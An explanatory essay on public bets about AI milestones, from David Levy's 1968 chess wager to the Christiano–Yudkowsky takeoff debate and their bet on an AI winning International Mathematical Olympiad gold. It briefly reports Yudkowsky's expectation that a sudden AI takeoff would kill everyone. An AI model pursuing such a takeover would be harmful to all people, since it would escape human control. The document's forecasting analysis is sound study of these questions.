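# Public bets on AI milestones as tests of strategic disagreement

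## What is a bet on an AI milestone, and why make one in public?

A bet on an AI milestone is an agreement between people with different expectations about AI. They choose something no machine has yet done, such as winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, set a date, and agree what each will pay or concede once the date has passed. Researchers have made such bets since at least 1968. The bettors usually care less about the money than about a larger disagreement over how fast AI will advance or how dangerous it will be, and they hope the result will show whose view of the future is more accurate.

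### The Levy bet

In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh during a workshop on machine intelligence, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy in a friendly game. McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy thought this was nonsense and offered to bet £500 against it. He was earning £895 a year, as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). Their host, Donald Michie, who ran the university's machine intelligence department, asked whether he could have half the bet. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) gives the same sum and split.

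Others joined the bet later. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, wanted to bet on five years, but Levy said that would be unfair to Papert, and they agreed to bet £250 on ten years. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had helped write a chess program, also bet £250. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250.

The deciding match took place in Toronto in 1978. Levy played Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion, which was written by David Slate and Larry Atkin and ran on a mainframe in Minnesota. He nearly lost the first of the six games but escaped with a draw. He won the next two by doing nothing "but doing it very carefully". The program could look only a few moves ahead, so he made quiet moves and waited for it to spoil its own position. In the fourth game he tried sharp tactical chess as an experiment and lost. He went back to waiting in the fifth and won, which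 put him ahead 3½–1½ and made the sixth game unnecessary.

In his chess column in *The Spectator* that November, Levy (1978) wrote that the match had been far harder than he "had dreamed possible" when he made the wager, and that the world champion might well be a program "within a decade or two". (IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.) Although Levy had won, his outlook was now much closer to the loser's. McCarthy sent a cheque and a friendly letter, while Kozdrowicki, by Levy's account, never paid. McCarthy explained that he did not mind losing because he had expected Levy to be beaten by an intelligent program, and the real progress had come from brute force, with programs examining enormous numbers of positions in a fairly dumb way.

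### The parts of a bet

Each party's *stake* is what they give up if they lose the bet. The *odds* are the ratio between the two stakes. Levy mentions no odds, so he and McCarthy presumably bet at even money, each risking as much as he stood to win. The *milestone* is the dated, observable AI achievement that decides the bet. In this case, it was a program beating Levy at chess by the end of August 1978.

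*Operationalisation* means turning a vague claim into an event that people can see happen or not happen. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made both a vague claim and a checkable one in an earlier talk. In the passage that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, he announced that machines able to "think" and "learn" already existed, and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Those terms would need much more precise definitions before anyone could bet on the claim. In the same talk he forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which people could bet on almost as stated.

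A bet usually leaves out part of the opinion behind it. McCarthy's opinion was about intelligent programs, but he bet on a chess result. Had Chess 4.7 won the 1978 match, he would have collected his money because of a program he did not regard as intelligent at all.

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that fix what counts as the event and who decides. An *adjudicator* is the person or panel who decides when the parties disagree. The Levy bet was made on a handshake and had neither. The bettors could have disagreed about the result, because Chess 4.7 beat Levy in the fourth game. Everyone evidently took "beat" to mean winning a match, not a single game, and Levy's column adds that a tied match would have won him the bet. Michie also made a side bet, also unwritten, that any program that beat Levy would be one Michie had helped to develop. The arrangement worked because the bettors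 were on good terms and the result was clear.

People had proposed a bet with tighter terms than this three centuries earlier. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) quotes a challenge from about 1651, in which physicians shut out by the medical schools offered to bet on whose treatments worked better. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers by lot, each treat half, and compare the number of funerals. Each side would deposit 300 florins beforehand.

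### What the stakes imply about belief

Suppose a bettor risks an amount L to win an amount W, and believes that she will win with probability p. On average she gains pW and loses (1 − p)L, so the bet is worth taking, in money terms, only if

pW − (1 − p)L ≥ 0, which rearranges to p ≥ L / (L + W).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*, at which she neither gains nor loses on average. At even odds, $100 against $100, it is 100/200, or 50%. At 3:1, the party who risks $300 to win $100 needs to be at least 300/400, or 75%, confident. The other party risks $100 to win $300 and needs only 25% confidence in the opposite outcome. The two thresholds always add up to 100%, so at these odds both parties expect to gain only if the one risking $300 puts the probability of the event above 75% and the other puts it below.

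An onlooker therefore learns whether each bettor thinks the event is more or less than 75% likely, but not how much more or less. Someone who thinks it 76% likely will take the $300 side and expect to make $4 on average. Someone who thinks it 99% likely will take the same side and expect to make $96.

Hanson applies the same arithmetic to Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist whose theory of continental drift most of his contemporaries dismissed as impossible. If Wegener could have offered a token bet at 1–4 odds, risking one unit to win four, he would in effect have claimed at least a 20% chance of vindication. His opponents would then have had to accept that estimate or bet against it, rather than only ridicule him.

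The choice of odds matters more than people tend to notice. During the 2012 American presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver offered a bet to Joe Scarborough, a television host who considered the race a toss-up. According to The Week's *Was Nate Silver wrong to offer Joe Scarborough a bet*, Silver's model then gave Barack Obama an 80.9% chance of winning, and Silver offered $1,000, later $2,000, on an Obama victory. If the stakes were equal, his break-even probability was 50%. Winning such a bet is some evidence that he was right to favour Obama, but he could have made the same bet with a forecast of 60%. To test the forecast itself, he would have had to bet at the odds it implied. The economist Alex Tabarrok put those odds at between 3 and 4 to 1 (75% to 80%) in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), on the blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that Silver should be willing to take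 either side at those odds, and could let a coin toss decide which.

The formula has limits. It counts only money, treats a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today, and assumes that the loser pays, which Kozdrowicki did not. Levy said that the publicity from his bet was very good for his career. A bettor who expects such a benefit may reasonably accept odds that his own probability would not justify. Fear of public embarrassment may also lead a bettor to turn down odds that look generous.

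### Four forms of bet

In the simplest form of bet, the loser pays the winner, as in the Levy bet. The break-even formula fits this form best because each side personally bears the loss.

In a second form of bet, the money goes to charity, as in Silver's offer, where the beneficiary was the American Red Cross. This avoids the appearance of gambling for profit, but it probably also weakens the incentive, at least for someone who would have given a similar sum anyway.

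Bettors can also stake only their reputations, with each publishing a probability for the same event. One advantage over a cash bet is that onlookers see both probabilities, not just a number somewhere between them, and can give more credit to whoever thought the outcome more likely. Similarly, under Hanson's rule for academic reputation, a person who is right against the majority should gain more than one who is right along with it.

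The last form is the *prepaid bet*, which is for catastrophes that would leave nobody able to collect. The optimist pays the pessimist up front, and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the catastrophe has not happened by the deadline.

Unlike all of these, a prediction market lets anyone buy or sell a contract that pays out if the event happens. The price moves with each trade and serves as a rough collective probability. A two-person bet has fixed odds and named parties, and it gives some evidence of what those two people believe but very little of what everyone else believes.

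### The advocates' case

The best-known arguments for betting in public come from Hanson, Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan, three economists at George Mason University. Hanson complained that academics are "rewarded mainly for telling a good story, rather than for being right". He wanted researchers to have to back their claims with at least token bets, and he wanted somebody to keep statistics on how well they did.

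Hanson's living example was Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist with an unorthodox theory of long-term weather cycles, whom academic meteorologists ignored. Corbyn bet on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the official British forecasters, and over six months he won 80% of some 25 bets a month. Hanson thought this record had earned Corbyn a hearing. He put the probability of doing this well by luck at between one in 200 and one in 10^20, depending on how independent the bets were. Bets on AI milestones may not be independent either. A single fast year of progress could decide a dozen of them, and someone who won them all would have been right only about the speed of progress.

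Tabarrok called a bet "a tax on bullshit". A bet costs someone more, on average, if he does not believe what he is saying, so willingness to bet signals honest belief. He proposed that the *New York Times*, whose public editor had scolded Silver, should stake part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side of his forecast and tell him which side only after the election. In *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), also on Marginal Revolution, he added that a tax reduces the supply of whatever it falls on, and that people who may have to bet think more carefully and write more precisely. He granted that a bet can mislead. The economist Noah Smith had once made bets with two people, each of whom thought him an idiot, and had arranged them so that he could not lose. Tabarrok thought such cases unusual and held that even small stakes change what people say, though that empirical claim is contested.

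Caplan has done the most to practise what he recommends. In the introduction to his blog, *Bet On It*, he gives three reasons for public bets: they turn "vague verbiage into precise statements", they reveal how much people really disagree about those statements, and they produce track records over the years. The second benefit can come even when no bet is made. Two people who have argued for months may discover, while writing the terms, that they expect the same things to happen, and so learn something about their argument.

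The main reason to bet in public is to leave a record of what each side predicted. Without one, Caplan complains in Bet On It's *Betting Rules*, pundits can celebrate forever because they "refuse to specify in advance what counts as victory". But he also promises, in his "Bettor's Oath" (Econlib, 2013), not to shame a defeated opponent, who he says has "far more honor" than people who never risk being wrong. When his colleague Tyler Cowen objected that an obligation to bet would be a tax on ideas, Caplan replied in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it would tax thinking out loud only when the thinker then refused "to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism".

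In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, Caplan compares winning one bet to winning one tennis match, which might be luck, and a long betting record to a tennis ranking, which probably reflects skill. He had won 14 bets out of 14 when he wrote that, and 23 out of 23 when he introduced the blog. The significance of a record also depends on the odds. A bettor who accepts only even-money bets that he is 95% sure to win, and is right about those chances, will win 23 in a row about 31% of the time. That streak would show better judgement than his opponents had, but not that he can predict the answer to a close question.

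### Timelines and takeoff

The larger disagreements behind these bets are mostly about timelines and takeoff. *Timelines* are beliefs about how soon AI with a given level of capability will exist. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI. People call an abrupt takeoff "hard" or "fast" and a gradual one "slow" or "smooth". Views on the two can vary separately, so one person may expect human-level AI in five years and a gradual takeoff, while another expects it in forty years and a takeoff that lasts a weekend.

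Timelines are easier to bet on than takeoff, because the parties can argue directly over a date. Takeoff begins only when AI has reached roughly human level, and a bettor who waits until then will get the answer too late to plan around it. To test a view of takeoff beforehand, a bettor has to find a nearer milestone that is more likely under that view than under the rival view, and then persuade the other side that it is.

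## Why did Christiano and Yudkowsky find so little to bet on?

In the autumn of 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several long conversations in an online chat room trying to turn their disagreement about takeoff into a bet. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had just founded the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the transcripts late that year. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, and Rob Bensinger of the institute sometimes acted as brokers.

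Christiano was more eager to bet than Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written that people who accepted arguments like Christiano's were the kind whom recent AI had caught unprepared. His examples were DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, its protein-structure system AlphaFold 2, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Christiano thought this was nonsense. He argued that if his reasoning was that bad, Yudkowsky should be able to name some future case where it would fail, and they could bet on it.

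### Two views of takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected AI to surpass people by a wide margin eventually, and both thought this dangerous, but they disagreed about the years leading up to it. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable in one industry after another, and investment to grow with it, perhaps into the trillions. He granted that big jumps happen, but mostly in fields where few people work. He expected that by the time AI could take over AI research, so many well-funded groups would be competing that nobody could easily leap ahead. He reasoned that if a system could improve itself to superhuman level in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached that level first.

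Yudkowsky thought general intelligence had a core that does little until enough of its parts are in place. His main evidence was that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. He also pointed to the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it went critical but still no use to anybody. He expected regulation to keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, so world output would grow at about its usual rate until a sudden takeoff killed everyone. He did not claim to know much about what would happen before then.

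Cotra compared the two views using the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk. Yudkowsky expected general AI to arrive like that flight, which nobody could have predicted by studying the earlier history of travel. Christiano thought the equivalent of the flight had already happened, perhaps in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition, and that AI was now in a long period of investment like the one that turned a poor prototype into an airline industry.

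### The offer to bet on anything

Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity Yudkowsky chose, preferably one related to AI. He later suggested language-model benchmarks, computer vision, industrial robotics, translation, and which company would achieve something first. He expected to beat Yudkowsky in practically every category.

Yudkowsky replied that a bet requires an actual disagreement, so he could not look up something that superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) were sure of and demand that Christiano bet against it. Christiano's offer was generous, but it left Yudkowsky to find the disagreement, and he had few specific expectations in which to look for one.

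They made some progress toward a bet on Codex, OpenAI's new model for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its revenue would rise quickly to something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised if Codex had stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere had adopted it within two. He said he might bet on "literally anything else but that" against a specific forecast. But Christiano was no more surprised than Yudkowsky by products that fail to make money. Only a big upward jump would have surprised him, so the bet had to be about whether revenue would grow smoothly or in jumps, and they could not agree on how to measure that. Yudkowsky added that competition might keep revenue low however useful the product was. Christiano conceded that programmers might adopt even a sudden improvement slowly, which would make revenue growth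 look smooth and give him an undeserved win.

### A basket of trends

Cotra proposed a more systematic bet, using a set of benchmarks on which performance rises predictably with model size. Christiano and Yudkowsky would bet on whether more than some number of them would rise above the trend within two or three years. She offered to find someone to do the legwork. It seemed like a natural bet because Christiano trusted such trends and Yudkowsky expected surprises.

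Yudkowsky thought their disagreement would disappear once they wrote down probabilities. Each man believed that his own view fit the present world well, so each would estimate how often trends break by checking how often they had broken before. Yudkowsky imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would call this a fine trend and agree to extrapolate it. Yudkowsky would protest that it was *his* trend, and Christiano would reply that anyone can follow a trend.

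The *likelihood ratio* of an outcome is its probability under one view divided by its probability under the rival view. Suppose both men study the same record and give each benchmark a 15% chance of breaking upward. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for both a break (15/15) and no break (85/85). There are no odds at which both men would expect to gain, and neither outcome would be evidence for one view over the other.

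Yudkowsky also objected that researchers work to raise benchmark scores, so he expected the scores to stay on trend even if they stopped reflecting the ability they were supposed to measure. He thought people's own impressions of a model's intelligence would be harder to distort, but also much harder to bet on.

Later the same day they came closer to a bet with a question about computing power. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever idea in a crowded field improved results more than quadrupling the computing power would, and that he would be more surprised each year as fields grew. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size. Christiano would count it as a significant strike against his view if, for example, DeepMind beat Google Brain at machine translation the next year using a tenth of the computing power. He had already conceded that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer,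 the design behind modern language models, reported much larger savings than he would have guessed, roughly a hundredfold on English–German translation.

This time they had a real disagreement and a date, but no reliable way to determine who was right. Yudkowsky doubted that developers of expensive models would publish the comparison, and nobody was likely to spend ten times the cost of a large model to settle their bet. They also had not agreed on which fields were crowded enough to count.

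### A bet that one side could win only at the end

In a 2018 essay, Christiano had defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Growth at the time was 3% to 4%, which doubles output in roughly twenty years. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, so the two clearly disagreed on this point.

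Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that Yudkowsky could win in time to collect. If Christiano was right, everyone would see the economy double in four years and he could collect. Yudkowsky would win on a one-year doubling, but he expected that to consist of an AI consuming the solar system after everyone had died. Christiano suggested a lower bar, a single year of 10% growth before the catastrophe, and Yudkowsky wanted to rule out a rebound from a pandemic year. But as Christiano told him, "you don't get to win until doom", so the lower bar did not solve the problem.

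A deadline would have fixed this, but the bet would then have tested timelines more than takeoff. If they had bet on 10% growth by 2030, for example, Yudkowsky could have collected in 2031, but he would also have collected if AI had simply developed slowly.

Yudkowsky named some signs that would make him think Christiano was right, such as a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, or fairly good programmers earning $20 million a year. But Christiano had never said that these things would happen soon, so their absence would not have counted against him.

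### A list of predictions to bet against

Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to make a list of bold predictions about the next few years that no ordinary superforecaster would make. If Christiano thought the future was that orderly, Yudkowsky could bet against the whole list without having his own forecast for any item.

Combining many forecasts into one bet can make a small disagreement worth betting on. Suppose Christiano lists 20 independent events and gives each a 90% chance, while Yudkowsky thinks such forecasts come true only 80% of the time. The outcome of one event would be weak evidence of who was right. But Christiano would put the chance of 17 or more coming true at 87%, and Yudkowsky would put it at 41%, so both should welcome an even-money bet on whether at least 17 do.

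The list never appeared, mainly because Christiano did not think his view implied strange predictions. He asked for questions instead and answered the ones he got. He gave a one-in-three chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024. By then, he expected real-time translation to be about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing quickly. He thought Google would probably be in the lead and that translation would make little money. Yudkowsky also expected it to be unprofitable. In comments after the transcripts appeared, Christiano complained of being asked to "say some stuff" while Yudkowsky predicted nothing. Yudkowsky answered that if Christiano found the world so orderly, he should not wait for questions.

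Yudkowsky said at one point that he might not take such a portfolio bet himself, but that onlookers might be surprised by how unpredictable the world looked under Christiano's probabilities. If so, those probabilities may have been broader than Yudkowsky supposed.

### Turner and Bensinger on what the failure meant

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, later cited these conversations as an example of how rarely people bet on existential risk from AI. He wrote that Christiano had tried to get Yudkowsky to bet, with almost no success. Bensinger objected that this was not an honest summary. Yudkowsky's position was that the eventual outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it, just as a physicist might foresee that people will one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing what rockets will be able to do in five years. Yudkowsky had also proposed the portfolio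 and spent hours looking for bets.

Turner was unmoved. He argued that Yudkowsky's view either made no near-term predictions that differed from the obvious ones or made only vague ones about predictability that were hard to bet on. By contrast, he said, he had dropped a theory of his own at once when an experiment seemed to refute it, though he had misread the data and later took the theory up again. He thought that under the portfolio proposal Christiano would take all the risk, while Yudkowsky judged him against an unstated baseline. He would have preferred a proposal with resolution criteria and a scoring rule for both men. He gave no credit for hours spent trying to find a bet, because that would reward people who wear down their opponents with talk.

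Bensinger is right that someone can predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. But his Moon example helps Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because the physicist relies on laws that people have tested in many other ways. Yudkowsky relied heavily on the single case of human evolution, and Christiano read that case differently. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should improve more steadily in AI.

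Someone who declines to predict the route also cannot claim its surprises as victories. Christiano said as much. He could accept a disagreement with no near-term consequences, but then Yudkowsky should not take credit for predicting recent events well. Yudkowsky had by then begun to soften the charge, saying that when he tried to use Christiano's style of reasoning himself, it seemed to work badly. Part of his evidence was also shaky. He remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but a reader checked and found forecasts of about 65% on two forecasting sites just before the match. (Other readers pointed out that AlphaGo's earlier win over the European champion had surprised more people.)

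But Turner goes too far in claiming that Yudkowsky's view did not constrain his expectations. In November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a new system that learned Atari games from very little play, and said that if the reports were true, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to current AI. The writer Gwern Branwen then estimated that it was about four times as efficient as its predecessor. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, which would make this one normal. DeepMind also published similar results almost immediately, which suggested that the small team behind EfficientZero was not far ahead of it. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain did not challenge Christiano's view and later conceded, "you win a Bayes point".

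A person who expects more surprises loses a little credit whenever nothing surprising happens. If Christiano gives an ordinary result 90% and Yudkowsky gives it 80%, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and it takes about six ordinary results to double Christiano's credit relative to Yudkowsky's. A single surprise, which Christiano gave 10% and Yudkowsky 20%, would cancel those six results. Neither man had written down probabilities for EfficientZero beforehand, so nobody can say how much it favored one over the other.

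Turner also blamed Yudkowsky alone for the failure to find bets, although Christiano's near-term forecasts were just as ordinary. The small number of bets shows how much their expectations overlapped, and it doesn't count against one view more than the other.

### Theories that agree until late

Two theories can give the same probability to everything that happens before the event they disagree about. All the evidence before that event then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so someone who starts with even odds between the theories will still have even odds the day before it.

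A reader of the transcripts suggested a simple model of AI improving AI that helps to show how this could happen. In one version, AI ability A grows at the rate

dA/dt = h + rA,

where h is the contribution of human researchers and r is how strongly AI speeds up its own improvement. While A is small, the second term hardly matters and progress is nearly a straight line. Suppose A starts at zero and h is 1 unit a year. After three years A is 3.05 if r is 0.01 and 3.24 if r is 0.05, a gap that noisy benchmarks could easily hide. After sixty years it is 82 in the first case and 382 in the second.

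Christiano thought this was the right kind of model, though he preferred versions in which growth speeds up even more. In all of them, AI helps a little with research before it helps a lot, so careful observers should see the effect coming. He expected AI to double the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then double it again about six months later, and again three months after that. Yudkowsky thought r might stay close to zero until the last important part was in place, in which case nobody could learn much by measuring it early.

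How gradually AI takes over AI research was therefore a good candidate for a *crux*, a question whose answer would change a party's mind about the larger dispute, and it could be answered before the end. But Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could measure AI progress as a whole, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. By November he found it more productive to disagree about the past. They argued over whether a human brain in an elephant's body would beat ordinary elephants in a fight without tools. Christiano thought it would, but this was also a question nobody could bet on.

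### From the Riemann hypothesis to the Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually settled on a question from mathematics. In September, Yudkowsky had looked for an event that would be some evidence for his view but played no part in Christiano's economic account. He had proposed a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, before AI transformed world economic growth. A proof would earn little money, so on Christiano's view it had no special role in the lead-up to general AI.

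Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a proof would come before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%. Yudkowsky explained that he was mainly confident that the growth would not come first, because he expected the world to end before it did. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at perhaps 65% if timelines were long and 40% if they were about five years. If the world ended before either event, nobody would be left to settle the bet. The next day Christiano added that a proof would not surprise him much.

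The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, avoided most of these difficulties. It has a set date, new problems and medal thresholds. A bet on it could be settled before any economic takeoff or human extinction, so either Christiano or Yudkowsky could gain credit for his forecast. In comments that November, the two men compared their probabilities that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky's was about twice Christiano's.

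Turner found the resulting bet on Olympiad problems weak and "unrelated" to the risk he cared about. His criticism had some merit, since Christiano's argument for smooth progress applied to crowded, well-funded fields, and few people were working on Olympiad problems in 2021. A sudden jump there would have shown that Christiano's forecast was too low, but his theory of takeoff allowed for it.

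## How was the Math Olympiad bet worded, disputed and settled?

In February 2022, shortly after OpenAI published some progress on proving competition problems, Christiano wrote up the two forecasts in a forum post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He wanted to state the predictions clearly, give both men a last chance to change them, and say in advance how the result would affect his views. The two men staked their reputations as forecasters but no money.

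### The two men's numbers

Contestants at the Olympiad get six problems worth seven points each, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. The score needed for gold changes from year to year. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold, under the same time limits, at any of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%, which he compared to being handed a forecast from Metaculus, a forecasting site, finding it absurd and doubling it. When a reader suggested betting on something he thought more likely than not, he answered that he wanted to get up to "a nice crawl first" and that it would be very hard to find an event to which he gave 75% and Christiano 25%.

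Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He would have liked to choose that problem after seeing each paper, but thought it better to commit to a rule. The hardest problem would normally be problem 6. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky never gave a probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

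The 4% forecast was closer to what Christiano believed. He thought a determined programmer could already get a machine to solve most geometry problems and many inequalities, but that the hardest problems, especially one-off puzzles that each need their own idea, would remain too hard for machines. Among people, the ability to solve those problems correlates fairly closely with winning gold. A machine might win gold without that ability, because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough, and one of the four contests might well have an easy set.

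Readers of Christiano's post disputed the gap between his 8% for gold and his 4% for the hardest problem, in opposite directions. One, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought gold was far more likely than the hardest problem. He pointed to 2015, when a specialised program might have handled the five easiest problems. It could have scored 35 points with no chance of solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. Another reader thought the hardest problem was the easier target, because Christiano's rule could select a problem that is difficult for people but trivial for a machine. Problem 3 in 2005, for instance, has a one-line proof if the program uses the right algebraic technique.

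Christiano put numbers on the second objection. He guessed that over four contests there might be a 10% chance of a similar inequality appearing as the hardest problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these gave 5%, more than the 4% he had given to the hardest problem being solved by any means. He kept his 4% estimate and said that readers could fairly count it against him if such a problem came up and was solved.

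### The credit at stake

A *bit of credit* is a doubling of one forecaster's weight relative to another's, earned by having given twice the probability to what happened. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI did, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit,

which he rounded to an eighth. The reader who set up a prediction market on the bet did a similar sum in play money. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 units, and Christiano risks 333 of his against 37 of Yudkowsky's. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 to Christiano's 667, or twice as much. If not, Christiano ends slightly ahead, with 1,037 to 963.

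Both men should have welcomed these payoffs, even though they look lopsided. By his own probability, Christiano expected to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bit. Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit. Either man would have needed at least twenty such bets to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano called this kind of update "slow going" and wished they had a bigger portfolio.

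Christiano had to treat Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16% to calculate a score, because "more than 16%" doesn't have a definite one. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want to gain more than a factor of two if gold happened, and asked him to publish a higher probability if so. If Yudkowsky had said 67% and Christiano 33%, Yudkowsky would still have gained one bit if gold happened, but he would have lost one bit if it didn't. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano settled on exactly 16%.

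One reader objected that nobody should double their trust in Yudkowsky because of a single contest that neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had studied much. The reader would have raised it by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. Doubling is correct for someone who takes a weighted average of the two men's forecasts and adjusts the weights only by their results. But readers already had other evidence about both men, and the bet mostly compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's. Christiano moved the claim about doubling to a footnote.

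The factor of two also compares only Yudkowsky and Christiano. A commenter who posted 30% under Christiano's announcement would gain about 0.9 bit on Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, since log₂(30/16) ≈ 0.91. Another forum user recalled, in a comment on *AI achieves silver medal standard* (2024), that in early 2023 he had bet Michael Vassar $500 at even odds that an AI would win gold by 2026. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, and that he would take Yudkowsky's side for different reasons. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion. If many people who did not share Yudkowsky's theory thought gold at least as likely as he did, then gold was good evidence against Christiano's 8% and much weaker evidence for the theory.

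### What Christiano promised to change

Christiano said that gold would raise his probability of powerful AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. For powerful AI, this doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. For a hard takeoff, the odds rise from 3:7 to 1:1, a ratio of about 2.3.

Together with his 8%, the takeoff figures imply that he gave AI about a 13% chance of winning gold if the world was heading for a hard takeoff and just under 6% if it was not. They also imply that if no AI had won gold by 2025, he should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

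In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he acknowledged that the bet was "mostly just a brute test" of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test extrapolation, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. It also wouldn't provide much evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, economically important fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

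That list is hard to reconcile with Christiano's statement that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that gold would suggest takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on steady gains from scaling up models. If progress can jump when somebody finally decides to work on a problem, perhaps the last steps to very powerful AI can also come as a jump. But his argument about crowded fields already allowed for a jump on Olympiad problems, so a gold medal should have changed his estimate less than he said it would. His figures were rough, and he qualified them with "maybe" and "something like that".

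He attached two conditions. A silver or bronze medal would not change his views or earn Yudkowsky anything, because he thought those results much more likely (he guessed 20%). If an AI won gold in some years but not all, and couldn't solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but the updates would be "somewhat more limited".

### Silver in 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two of its systems had solved four of that year's six problems, for 28 of 42 points, near the top of the silver range. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in a language that a computer can check, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the geometry problem, in 19 seconds. According to *AI achieves silver medal standard*, the conditions were quite different from the contest's, because people had translated the problems into formal language by hand and the systems took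 up to three days to solve some of them.

Under Christiano's terms, nobody won anything for this. A commenter argued that people should update partway immediately, because the market then gave gold a 69% chance and Yudkowsky could expect to win more than half a bit. That estimate is correct (0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 is about 0.65), and onlookers have no good reason to wait for the official date before learning from a near miss.

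Another commenter thought that DeepMind had given AlphaProof the answers. Problems 1, 2 and 6 ask contestants to find an answer and prove it correct, and finding the answer is often a good part of the difficulty. The commenter probably withdrew the claim after others pointed to a statement by Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians DeepMind had asked to evaluate the solutions, that the system had found the answers itself.

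### Arguments over the terms

The bet had a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, on Manifold, a prediction site where people trade mostly with play money. The market's creator, who posts as Austin, copied Christiano's summary of the bet into the description and promised to resolve the market to yes if either bettor acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Traders found many gaps in the summary, and before the 2025 contest Christiano posted a long clarification of what would make him concede.

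The open-source rule caused the least dispute, although enforcing it would have reversed the result. Both forecasts referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition whose organisers required entrants to publish the AI's code before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky had noticed this in 2021, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and restated his forecast as being about technical capability. Christiano did not insist on the rule. A trader on Manifold pointed out that it was meant to let outsiders confirm that the AI had not seen the problems in advance; without it, everyone would have to rely on what the companies said.

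The Grand Challenge also called for formal proofs, but Christiano accepted proofs in either formal or ordinary language. Proofs in ordinary language had to meet the standard applied to contestants, and the AI could draft many but had to submit one. For formal proofs, people could translate the problem into formal language, as long as the translation would not really help a human contestant. If the problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, the AI had to find the answer. There would be no partial credit. Christiano was willing to let a company grade its own AI's work if the grading looked defensible, and he did not want to quibble over whether a solution earned six points or seven.

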